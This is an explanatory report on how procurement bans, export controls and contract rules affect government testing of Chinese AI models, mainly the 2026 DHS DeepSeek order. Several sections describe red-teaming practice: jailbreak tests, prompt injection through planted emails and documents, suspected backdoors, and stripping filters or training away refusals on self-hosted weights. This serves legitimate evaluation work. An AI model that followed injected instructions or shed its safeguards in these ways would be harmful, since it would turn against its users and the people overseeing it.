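# Testing foreign AI models under procurement bans and export controls

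## What does testing a foreign AI model involve, and which rules can affect it?

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of structured tests of what the model can do, what it refuses to do, and whether an attacker can turn it against its user. Governments evaluate both foreign and domestic models. Some governments also bar certain foreign models, especially Chinese ones, from official use, and these bans can conflict with testing. In the United States, Nagle reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) that the Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. But the job of CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, includes testing such models for hidden dangers, which is hard to do without running them.

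How seriously a rule conflicts with testing depends on how the evaluator obtains the model and what kind of rule it is. A ban on buying a product covers different acts than a ban on having it on a government computer.

### Who does the testing

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had a third name, CAISSI, because the federal government now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill explained in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Its reports on Chinese models use the older abbreviation. According to the office's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include assessing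 "adversary" systems for security vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST can issue guidelines but cannot make them binding, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out. The office is also close to politics. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to bring three of its senior officials under White House direction.

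The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models and studies ways to reduce their risks. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the *AI Security Institute* page on the government's general website places it in the Cabinet Office. One of the two is presumably out of date. In one comparison, UK AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

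Government institutes use some tests built by others. Carnegie Mellon University developed one of the main hacking benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) that CAISI uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote under a research agreement with CAISI and then put to about 30 models. Developers also test their own models, but they choose what to report. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published coding scores but no benchmark results on hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

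### What the tests measure

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, safeguards and security in a single report, and so serves as a good specimen.

Capability tests measure the most a model can do. One example is ExploitBench, the Carnegie Mellon benchmark, which covers 41 known security holes in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each hole, the model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of possible milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

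CAISI combines many such scores using item response theory, a method from the marking of school exams. Each model *i* has a capability level θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so a model whose level equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a given task by ten. On that scale, GLM-5.2 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was half a year older.

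A high score does not show how much a model helps a particular person do harm. Evaluators call this uplift, meaning the help a user gets beyond what they already knew. Uplift is harder to measure, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on a draft method as recently as November.

Safeguard tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first unaltered and then with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to stop a model from refusing. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. Scale AI found something similar with DualChem, where even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it.

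Security tests examine risks to the model's own user. In some, CAISI has the model work as an assistant in a simulated office, hides an attacker's instructions among invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and measures how often the model obeys them. No publicly known attack hijacked GLM-5.2 in this way. Other security tests examine the code a model writes. Just Security cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

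The distinction between these kinds of test helps explain why a government would want to examine a model it has already banned. The ban protects officials from a model that leaks data or follows an attacker's instructions, but it does not stop a criminal elsewhere from downloading the same model and using it to break into a hospital network. Only capability and safeguard tests give any idea of how much the model would help that criminal.

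### Four ways to reach a model

An evaluator's options depend first on how the developer released the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. An API-only model stays on servers run by its developer or a licensed host. Outsiders can use it only through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its responses. The leading Chinese developers mostly publish weights, and the leading American ones mostly do not.

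**Self-hosting** means running a downloaded copy of a model on hardware that the evaluator owns or rents. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, ran them on its own cloud servers and never queried Z.ai's API. Self-hosting keeps the developer from learning anything about the tests. It also lets the evaluator repeat a test on the identical model a year later, or alter the copy, for instance by training away its refusals. The drawback is that the evaluator must supply the hardware, and CAISI needed several types of high-end data-centre chip.

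**A domestic host** is a company in the evaluator's own country that has downloaded the weights and sells access to them. Microsoft, for example, announced that it would offer DeepSeek-R1. The evaluator needs no special chips, and no data has to go to the developer. But the host decides which version to serve and which filters to add, so the test measures the host's product as much as the model. CAISI avoided such hosts for GLM-5.2 and warned that results from them may differ, especially on security and safeguards. The host also may not have tested the model itself. According to Just Security, Microsoft's documentation now leaves the evaluation of open-weight Chinese models to the customer.

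**The developer's own API** is usually the only way to test an API-only model. It can matter for open-weight models too, because the weights are sometimes released after the service. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. Testing through the developer's API gives the developer every test question. A test loses its value once models have trained on its questions, which is why Scale AI withheld DualChem's data. The developer can also change the model, or the filters around it, between one day's test and the next.

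**Privileged access** means that the developer lets an evaluator test a model before release, or switches off protections that ordinary customers face. Switching off protections matters because a model that declines to write an attack scores the same as one that cannot. For its capability comparisons, CAISI therefore used versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards, the filters that surround a model and block certain requests or answers. The models still had the refusals built in by training. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release. Smaller evaluators have more difficulty getting privileged access. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that some providers give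 special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attack have much more trouble getting it.

Self-hosting gives part of the same freedom without anyone's permission. System-level filters sit outside the weights, so a downloaded copy comes without them.

### The rules and whom they bind

A procurement ban stops public bodies from buying a product and often requires them to remove it from their systems. One form in the United States is the exclusion and removal order, which the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 authorizes. The ban binds public buyers directly and affects suppliers indirectly, since an agency may have to refuse software that contains a banned model. The US order on DeepSeek does not stop American businesses or individuals from using it, according to Yonhap's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian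 agencies* (2026). The difficult questions for a government evaluator are whether a free download counts as procurement and whether the duty to remove a product extends to a test copy.

Bans on government devices and systems apply even if nobody paid for the model. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of concerns about data collection and leaks. Such rules bind officials and the departments that manage their computers. Their effect on testing therefore depends largely on whether a laboratory server that is cut off from the office network counts as a government system.

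Domestic-sourcing rules require public bodies to buy domestic products or give them preference. They put every foreign product at a disadvantage, and need not name a supplier or be based on any alleged danger. Such a rule could apply to the model itself and to any foreign chips or cloud services an evaluator wants to rent for the test.

Export controls restrict what an organisation sends abroad rather than what it acquires. They require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information to certain countries, firms or people, and they bind the sender, whether it is a ministry, a university or a private company. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence, and it includes Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu. An evaluator who downloads Z.ai's weights is bringing something into the country, but one who wants to send Z.ai a detailed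 account of a flaw in its model has to check whether that requires a licence.

Under private law, the developer's own terms bind whoever accepts them, through a licence on the weights or the conditions of an API account. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. An evaluator who plans to rent Kimi K3 from a large domestic host therefore depends on that host reaching an agreement with Moonshot.

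A government can write a testing exception (a clause or waiver that allows a banned product for research, testing or evaluation) into its own ban, but not into a foreign company's licence. An entry in the table means that a conflict could arise, not that the law forbids the test.

| Access route | Procurement ban | Device and system ban | Domestic-sourcing rule | Export controls | Developer's terms |
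|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | Does a free download count as procurement? Must the agency delete test copies? | The weights sit on the evaluator's machine, which may be a government system | Could apply to the model, or to rented chips and servers | Little leaves the country, unless the evaluator sends findings to the developer | Licence conditions on using or altering the weights |
| Domestic host | The agency pays a home company for a service with a banned model inside | The model runs elsewhere, but officials reach it from government machines | Is the product the host's or the foreign developer's? | Mainly a matter for the host, if it deals with a listed developer | The host's conditions, plus any licence clause aimed at hosts |
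| Developer's API | The agency may have to pay the banned supplier itself | Government machines exchange data with the developer's servers | The service is plainly foreign | Prompts, files and code go to the developer | Account conditions may limit attack-style testing; the developer can close the account |
| Privileged access | An agreement with a banned supplier, perhaps without payment | Depends on whose machines run the test | Could apply if the agreement counts as a purchase | Technical exchange in both directions, possibly with a listed firm | The developer negotiates the conditions, which may cover publication |

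## May US federal evaluators still run Chinese models under the bans in force?

US federal evaluators may still run most Chinese models. A Homeland Security order of July 2026 binds civilian agencies across the federal government, but DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer it names, so CAISI may still download and run a model from Z.ai or Moonshot. DeepSeek's models are a harder case because the order requires agencies to remove the company's products from their systems. An agency that wants an exception must request one in writing, but by the most natural count, the deadline for requests passed four weeks before the government published the order.

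### The 2018 act

The order's legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the act to 2017, when Homeland Security barred agencies from using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Congress then created a permanent procedure for such suppliers.

The procedure starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body to which anyone inside or outside government can refer a supplier. The council reviews public and non-public information and recommends what to do. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that Homeland Security can turn a recommendation into an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director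 of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. For an evaluator who paid nothing for a model, an order's requirement to remove products matters more than its ban on buying them.

The first order under the act came from the intelligence director and concerned Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software. It took effect on July 11, 2025, but the government did not publish it until September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). An order can therefore bind agencies for weeks before outsiders can read it. The Acronis order has no end date and covers only intelligence contracts and systems.

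Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reported that the federal appeals court in Washington read the act broadly when it backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The dispute did not involve testing, but the ruling offers little support for an argument that the act exempts laboratories.

### What the DeepSeek order requires

Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, dated July 24, 2026, after reviewing a recommendation from the council. Homeland Security filed a notice with the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on October 19, and the journal published it the next day with the order attached. The exclusion may have begun before July 24. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) cites a CyberScoop report that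 Mullin had already directed the exclusion in a June 26 letter. The published order does not explain the discrepancy.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order, which requires agencies to immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement. The exclusion covers approved-product lists, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces, so an official cannot get around the ban by choosing DeepSeek from a catalogue someone else approved.

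Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems "immediately after the issuance of the Order, or seek an Exception". This includes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Agencies would have to remove an American company's help-desk tool that runs a DeepSeek model on an American server, even if no data ever reached China. The same seems to apply to R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to undo Chinese censorship. Vendors need not advertise which model their software runs on, so agencies may struggle to find all such products. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) also raised the difficulty of finding them.

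The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems or to their compartmented information systems, which hold especially sensitive intelligence. National security systems are, roughly, those that hold classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons. Other rules govern them, including the law of December 2025.

Homeland Security's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's online service. The company's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to enter private companies' infrastructure. Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track the user's device. Officials' prompts could reveal government business, and security researchers found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. None of this applies to a copy of the weights on a machine with no connection to DeepSeek. But Homeland Security also wrote in the order that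 "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which does apply to a downloaded copy. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) notes that the order's scope is broader than its discussion of hosted services. EconoTimes found no confirmed breach in the public order. Homeland Security is acting on a suspicion about the models, and checking such suspicions is part of CAISI's job.

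### The exception procedure and its dates

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days after the order is issued. It must give a "compelling justification", for instance that removal would harm its mission-critical work or the national interest, and describe any other measures it would take to limit the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of Homeland Security, the department that issued the ban, approves or rejects the request in writing.

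The notice does not specify how to count the 60 days. There are three possible starting points:

| Start of the 60 days | Last day to apply | Position on October 20, when the order appeared |
|---|---|---|
| June 26, the reported date of Mullin's letter | August 25 | Closed for eight weeks |
| July 24, the date on the order | September 22 | Closed for four weeks |
| October 20, publication in the Federal Register | December 19 | Newly open |

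The period runs from "issuance", which suggests a start date of July 24, and EconoTimes also treats it as over by the time of publication. An agency that missed the September 22 deadline could argue for the October date, but the removal duty also started at issuance, and it would be strange for the word to mean two different days in one order.

The late publication probably hurt agencies less than these dates suggest. Agencies needed the order in hand to act on it immediately, so the Commerce Department presumably had it in July and had two months to apply for an exception on CAISI's behalf. Outsiders didn't know about the order before it was published, so a university group that shares a government computer, for example, could not urge its partner agency to request an exception.

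A more serious problem for evaluators is that the window for exceptions opens only once. That suits an office that needs time to replace an installed DeepSeek product, but evaluators need access to each new release, and nobody in September could have described a model that DeepSeek might publish the following spring. An exception for all DeepSeek models, limited to evaluation on isolated machines, would solve this, whereas one for a named version would be out of date within months. The secretary must review the order within a year and annually after that, though the order sets no specific date. Homeland Security could use the review to add a standing exception for testing.

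There is no public record of an exception for CAISI or anyone else, but this is weak evidence that none exists. EconoTimes noted that the public documents do not show whether any agency applied. CISA could also hold an approval that has not been made public.

### Does the order cover a test copy at CAISI?

The order binds CAISI because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, a civilian department. Whether the order forbids a test depends on whether a downloaded model counts as a DeepSeek "product" and whether a test machine counts as an agency "system".

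The procurement ban is hard to apply to model weights downloaded free from Hugging Face, because nothing is bought. It would apply if CAISI paid DeepSeek for access to its API. If CAISI instead rented a DeepSeek model from an American host, the host's service would be a third-party product built on DeepSeek, and the agency would have to remove it immediately.

The duty to remove a product applies even if the agency did not buy it. Orders under the 2018 act apply to "covered articles". The official entry in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* shows that the Acronis order used this term for the products that intelligence agencies had to remove. Section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code defines covered articles to include information technology. The general federal definition of information technology, in section 11101 of title 40, includes software and depends on whether an agency uses the technology,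 not whether it paid for it. A set of model weights and the program that runs them fit these definitions fairly easily.

A reasonable argument can be made that the act does not bar CAISI from testing DeepSeek's models. Inside Government Contracts describes the council's task as judging products that suppliers offer "for end-use to the Government". CAISI does not use the models in that sense, just as a police laboratory does not use the drugs it analyses. It also does not need to trust the models, because it runs them to find out what is wrong with them. Testing therefore serves the act's purpose if that purpose is to keep officials from depending on a dangerous supplier.

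The order's exception procedure weakens this argument. An agency can request an exception on the ground that its mission requires a DeepSeek product, so a lawyer would ask why CAISI also needs an unwritten exemption. For an official who has to sign off on a test, the safer reading is the literal one, under which CAISI must delete its copy or hold an exception.

Isolating the machine does not obviously exempt a test from the ban. The general federal definition of an information system, in section 3502 of title 44, is a set of information resources organised for purposes such as collecting, processing and using information. It has no exemption for computers cut off from the office network. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled, those servers were very likely an agency system. Isolation makes the test much less dangerous, so it belongs among the safeguards listed in an exception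 request. Homeland Security encourages agencies to monitor their traffic, keep fuller logs and tighten controls on outgoing data until they remove the products, which means that even a well-guarded DeepSeek product must be removed.

Without an exception, CAISI could still test Chinese models on a national security system, which the order does not cover. A system's status depends on the information or work it handles, so an agency cannot create a national security system by relabelling a server. Tests on a classified system also require staff with security clearances, and the results would be harder to publish. CAISI could instead rely on UK AISI, which the order does not bind and which has tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. The order does not require agencies to delete old results, so CAISI can still compare new models with the DeepSeek scores it recorded before July, but it could not run the old model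 on a new benchmark.

If CAISI tested a DeepSeek model on an ordinary civilian system after July 24, that would be the best evidence of how the government itself interprets the order. It would mean either that CAISI holds an exception or that the Commerce Department doesn't think the order prevents such tests. It is unclear whether CAISI has run one. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, ten months before the order, and its later assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 concern developers that the order does not name. A new CAISI report on DeepSeek would settle little unless it gave the test dates, since the tests could have taken place before the order.

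### The December 2025 law on intelligence systems

Congress had already dealt with DeepSeek on some of the systems that Mullin's order leaves out. AGORA's *Prohibition on use of DeepSeek on intelligence community systems* reproduces Section 6604 of the annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2025. The section works indirectly, by instructing the Director of National Intelligence to write standards that require the removal of DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors or others operate for them. The director had 60 days, ending in early 2026, to produce the first version.

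The law requires these standards to include exceptions "for national security purposes and research activities", and rules for limiting the risk whenever someone relies on an exception. This is effectively a testing exception. It does not depend on an application deadline, and the official who writes the standards must include it but decides how broad it is.

The law also covers less than Mullin's order. It applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", which plainly includes the phone app and the website. It is doubtful that this definition covers a bare weight file that an analyst runs with other software, and it has no equivalent of the order's language on third-party products.

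Oddly, an intelligence agency researcher working on a classified network has a statutory research exception, while a CAISI researcher using an isolated server with no classified information must rely on a request to CISA or a favorable reading of the order. CAISI cannot use the intelligence agencies' exception for its own civilian machines. At most, it could benefit if its staff ran a test on an intelligence agency's system.

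Before Homeland Security's order, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had suggested a ban with a broader exception. Wiley Connect's *Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Triggers a Wide U.S. Policy Response* reports that the committee's rule would have barred buying AI systems based on Chinese models "except for appropriate intelligence and research purposes". Neither Bot Mutiny's account of the order nor EconoTimes' mentions a general exception like this. The drafters may have thought case-by-case requests would be enough, or they may not have had CAISI in mind.

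### Device bans in single departments

Several departments imposed their own restrictions well before 2026. The US Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek for work or privately. The Commerce Department's ban matters more here because it covers CAISI's staff. According to SC Media's *DeepSeek prohibited across US Commerce Department bureaus*, which relayed a Reuters report, the department banned DeepSeek on all government-issued devices. Staff were told in a letter not to download, view or access "any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek".

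Read literally, the ban would stop a CAISI employee from fetching the weights from Hugging Face on an office laptop, because DeepSeek's page there is a website related to DeepSeek and opening it counts as viewing it. The ban may not cover a rented cloud server, which people don't usually consider a government-issued device. The ban dates from early 2025, and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek models appeared that September, so the department evidently found a way to reconcile the two.

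That history is only mildly reassuring about the 2026 order. The Commerce Department could interpret or waive its own letter for one of its offices. It cannot do that with an order from Homeland Security, where CISA decides on exceptions.

### The preference for American AI

The United States also has a domestic-sourcing rule for AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI. It directs agencies to maximize their use, as far as the law allows, of AI products and services developed and produced in the United States.

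This preference does not prevent a test on downloaded weights. It guides agencies when they acquire AI, and it makes sense only where an American product could do the same job. An agency can choose an American chatbot for its staff, but an evaluator that needs to know whether GLM-5.2 can break into a hospital network has to test GLM-5.2 itself. The memorandum could have more influence on an evaluator's other spending, for example on which models it uses to grade answers or write test code.

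Contract terms are beginning to give such preferences more force. In October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, issued an AI purchasing policy that agencies can use ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The resulting contract clause, which the law firm Wiley describes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, took effect on October 19. It applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Some of its provisions set requirements for the origin, ownership or foreign control of openly licensed components and fully open models.

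Whether the clause applies to CAISI again depends on how it gets access to the model. A self-hosted copy involves no contract for a language model, so the clause does not apply. If CAISI rents a Chinese model from an American host through a GSA contract, the clause may well apply, and someone has to check whether the model's origin is acceptable. The clause could also help evaluators. It is meant to safeguard government data, and it defines a category for records that reveal the government's non-public activities or methods. A host's log of CAISI's hacking prompts seems to fall in that category, and CAISI has good reason to keep those prompts out of anyone's training data.

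### Chinese developers that the order leaves out

The order names Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co. and its affiliates. It does not name Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) or MiniMax, and no comparable order requires civilian agencies as a whole to remove those companies' models. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the order and argued that his No Adversarial AI Act, if passed, would build on it by banning all foreign-adversary models from federal systems. This implies that the order does not already ban them all.

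On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory that accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of extracting huge quantities of output from American models to train their own. The advisory is a warning and does not require agencies to delete anything. Bot Mutiny notes that the DeepSeek order does not cite it.

The Entity List does not match the order either, so an evaluator cannot infer from one what the other will allow. Z.ai is on the list, yet CAISI could download and test GLM-5.2. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration was holding off on adding DeepSeek to the list, although an interagency panel had approved the step. A month later, Mullin ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

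The order covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase that leaves some doubt even about developers the order does not name. Chinese laboratories borrow freely from each other's published work, and Moonshot built Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, on the architecture that DeepSeek released with V3. Moonshot trained its own weights, and the more sensible reading is that the phrase means products with a DeepSeek model inside. But "implementations" is a loose word, and software that runs a borrowed design may contain DeepSeek's code as well as its ideas. A cautious agency lawyer might want an answer from CISA before approving a test of such a model.

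The council could also recommend an order against another Chinese developer at any time. If Homeland Security handled it as it handled DeepSeek, the order would take effect on the day it was issued but would not be made public for almost three months. CAISI would have to stop any test already running or apply for an exception, and the academics and companies waiting for the results would not know why none had been published.

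## Do the bans reach contractors, universities and private evaluators?

The DeepSeek order binds agencies, but part of it also applies to contractors through their federal contracts. A company that tests AI models for a civilian agency must keep DeepSeek out of that work once the order applies to its contract. Some state bans can cover public universities, so a professor at a state university may be unable to run a DeepSeek model on the university's computers. A private laboratory that takes no public money and uses no public network has no duties under these bans.

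### How a federal order reaches a contractor

Exclusion and removal orders apply to private companies through a contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. The Defense Department, GSA and NASA created the clause through an interim rule that took effect on December 4, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023).

The Federal Acquisition Regulation clause *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders—Prohibition* (2023) forbids a contractor to "provide or use as part of the performance of the contract" anything from an excluded supplier. Homeland Security's orders apply to all contracts except those the Defense Department awards.

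The contractor must search SAM.gov, the government's contracting database, for new orders at least every three months. If a new order could affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking through information it already has. It doesn't have to pay for an audit. If it finds that it supplied or used an excluded product in its federal work, it has three business days to report the contract number, the product and the supplier. Within another ten business days, it must describe how it tried to prevent this and what it will do differently. Subcontractors have the same duties, except for the regular search.

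A new order does not change an existing contract until the agency modifies the contract. *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten purchasing rules, gives agencies up to six months to do so after the office that needs the work decides that the order should apply. However, Inside Government Contracts noted after the Acronis order that a contractor has to report an excluded product even if its contract does not yet prohibit it. Such a report is only informational, but the agency may end the contract because of what it discloses.

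Under these intervals, an evaluator that searched SAM.gov on October 1, 2026, almost three weeks before the DeepSeek order became public, would not have to search again until January 1, 2027, unless its contracting officer told it to. The evaluator could have used DeepSeek in federal work for five months after the date on the order without breaking its contract.

Agencies have also begun to replace the clause. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation 25-23* moved the prohibition to a new part of the rulebook, and the Department of Energy's (2026) published text contains a successor clause, 52.240-91. The core prohibition is the same, but the successor requires a report within 72 hours. An evaluator with two federal contracts may therefore have two different deadlines for reporting the same mistake.

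### What counts as "use"

The Acronis order of 2025 was the first real test of the clause, and lawyers quickly found that a key term was undefined. A contractor knows whether it sells Acronis software to the government, but it may struggle to tell whether it uses the software in performing a contract. The National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025) pointed out that neither the statute nor the regulations explain what such use means. A contractor trade group had asked the rule's drafters for guidance, and until they gave it, companies could only guess.

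A company's head office might back up all its files with Acronis, including those of one federal project. Morgan Lewis described the clause as barring products used "to support a federal contract", which could include that backup. Another article in the National Law Review stressed that the clause concerns use in performing the covered contract, not "use" in the broader sense of Section 889. On that reading, it is much less clear that the clause covers a company-wide backup system.

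Section 889, a 2018 law, prohibits federal contractors from using telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese makers as an essential part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. In the successor clause, the telecommunications ban applies "regardless of connection to contract", while a separate paragraph bans products named in supply-chain orders only in the performance of the contract. This difference is the best textual evidence that a contractor may use DeepSeek in its other business.

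The drafters kept that division when they proposed permanent rules in June 2026. *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposal also expressly exempts "testing services" from what counts as using covered telecommunications equipment. The proposal has no matching exemption for supply-chain orders. An evaluator's lawyer could cite the telecommunications exemption as evidence that the drafters do not regard testing as ordinary use. The government's lawyer would reply that the drafters know how to exempt testing and did not do so for supply-chain orders. The government's argument seems stronger, because a contractor that runs a model to deliver test results is plainly using it to perform the contract.

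### An evaluator with a federal contract and other clients

A company might write hacking tests for the Commerce Department and also test DeepSeek for a bank that is considering it. Once the order applies to its federal contract, the company's position depends on how well it separates the two jobs.

| What the company does with a DeepSeek model | Likely position under the clause |
|---|---|
| Tests it for the bank, separately from federal work | Allowed |
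| Tests it because the federal contract asks for DeepSeek results | Prohibited without a waiver |
| Uses it to grade answers or write code for the federal tests | Prohibited without a waiver |
| Reuses the bank's results in a report to the agency | Unclear |
| Runs it for the bank on servers that also hold federal work | Unclear, and prohibited if the company operates the servers on the agency's behalf |

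The reused results are a difficult case. A table of scores is the company's own work, not a DeepSeek product, and the company ran the model for the bank. But if it ran the model partly to fill a gap in the agency's report, it used DeepSeek in federal work. The order also refers to third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations," which might include some benchmarks. A benchmark designer may run several models on draft questions and discard the questions that are too easy. If one of those models came from DeepSeek, a strict official could argue that the designer used DeepSeek to develop the benchmark.

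Inside Government Contracts explains that a removal order can cover federal information systems that contractors operate for the government. A contractor that also uses those servers for private clients would be wise to keep DeepSeek off them, even for private work.

The company cannot apply for a waiver itself. It can tell the contracting officer why it needs the product, and the officer decides whether the agency should pursue a waiver or do something else, such as hiring a supplier that does not need one. Switching suppliers can work for backup software but not for a test of DeepSeek, since every supplier would have to run the same model. *FAR Overhaul* allows an agency to request a waiver for a whole class of purchases or for "other activities", which is broad enough to cover all evaluation contracts. But the DeepSeek order has its own 60-day window for exceptions, which has probably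 closed.

Some evaluators work with the government without a procurement contract. Scale AI wrote its chemistry benchmark, DualChem, under a research agreement with CAISI. Under federal law, a cooperative research and development agreement is not a procurement contract, so it does not automatically include the clause. If a partner under such an agreement tests DeepSeek on its own machines, at its own expense and for its own publication, the order probably does not cover the testing. CAISI could then read the published scores. This may be the simplest way for CAISI to learn about new DeepSeek models without an exception, though it would have little control over which tests the partner ran.

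Contractors may also be more cautious than the law requires. In 2026, when the government moved against Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* advised contractors to list their uses of Anthropic's technology in both commercial and federal work. It also suggested planning how to "discontinue or compartmentalize" that use. An evaluator that earns most of its income from federal work could reasonably turn down a small private job testing DeepSeek.

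### State bans and public universities

State bans apply to a state's own employees, equipment and networks, whether or not a federal contract is involved. In many states, these include the employees, equipment and networks of public universities. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Lee, Huffman and Adetula, 2025) describes the first three state bans, all from the two weeks after DeepSeek became widely known in the United States.

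Texas acted first. On January 31, 2025, Governor Greg Abbott banned AI applications affiliated with China, including DeepSeek, from "state government-issued devices". The ban covers more developers than the federal order, since applications from Alibaba and Moonshot are also affiliated with China. New York followed on February 10 with a ban on DeepSeek's AI application on "state government-managed devices and networks". The word "managed" may affect whether the ban covers a public university that runs its own computers.

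Virginia's Executive Order 46, which Governor Glenn Youngkin signed on February 11, is the most detailed. It prohibits:

- agency staff, including contract employees, from downloading DeepSeek's AI to state-issued devices or using it there
- any person or entity that contracts with the state from doing so on equipment the state owns or leases
- any person at all from doing so through wireless networks that the state owns, operates or maintains

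A university laboratory could come under all of these rules. If the university counts as a state agency, a professor is not allowed to download DeepSeek's weights to a laboratory server, and an outside company helping with the test is not allowed to run the model there. The rule on wireless networks could also apply to a visiting student who uses a private laptop on the campus Wi-Fi.

The states' reasons for their bans, like most of Homeland Security's, apply poorly to an isolated test. New York cited foreign surveillance and censorship, and Abbott spoke of "data-harvesting AI". But Virginia's order covers downloading and using DeepSeek's AI on state equipment, whether or not any data leaves the machine. New York's ban covers an "application", so there is more room to argue that it doesn't cover a file of weights alone.

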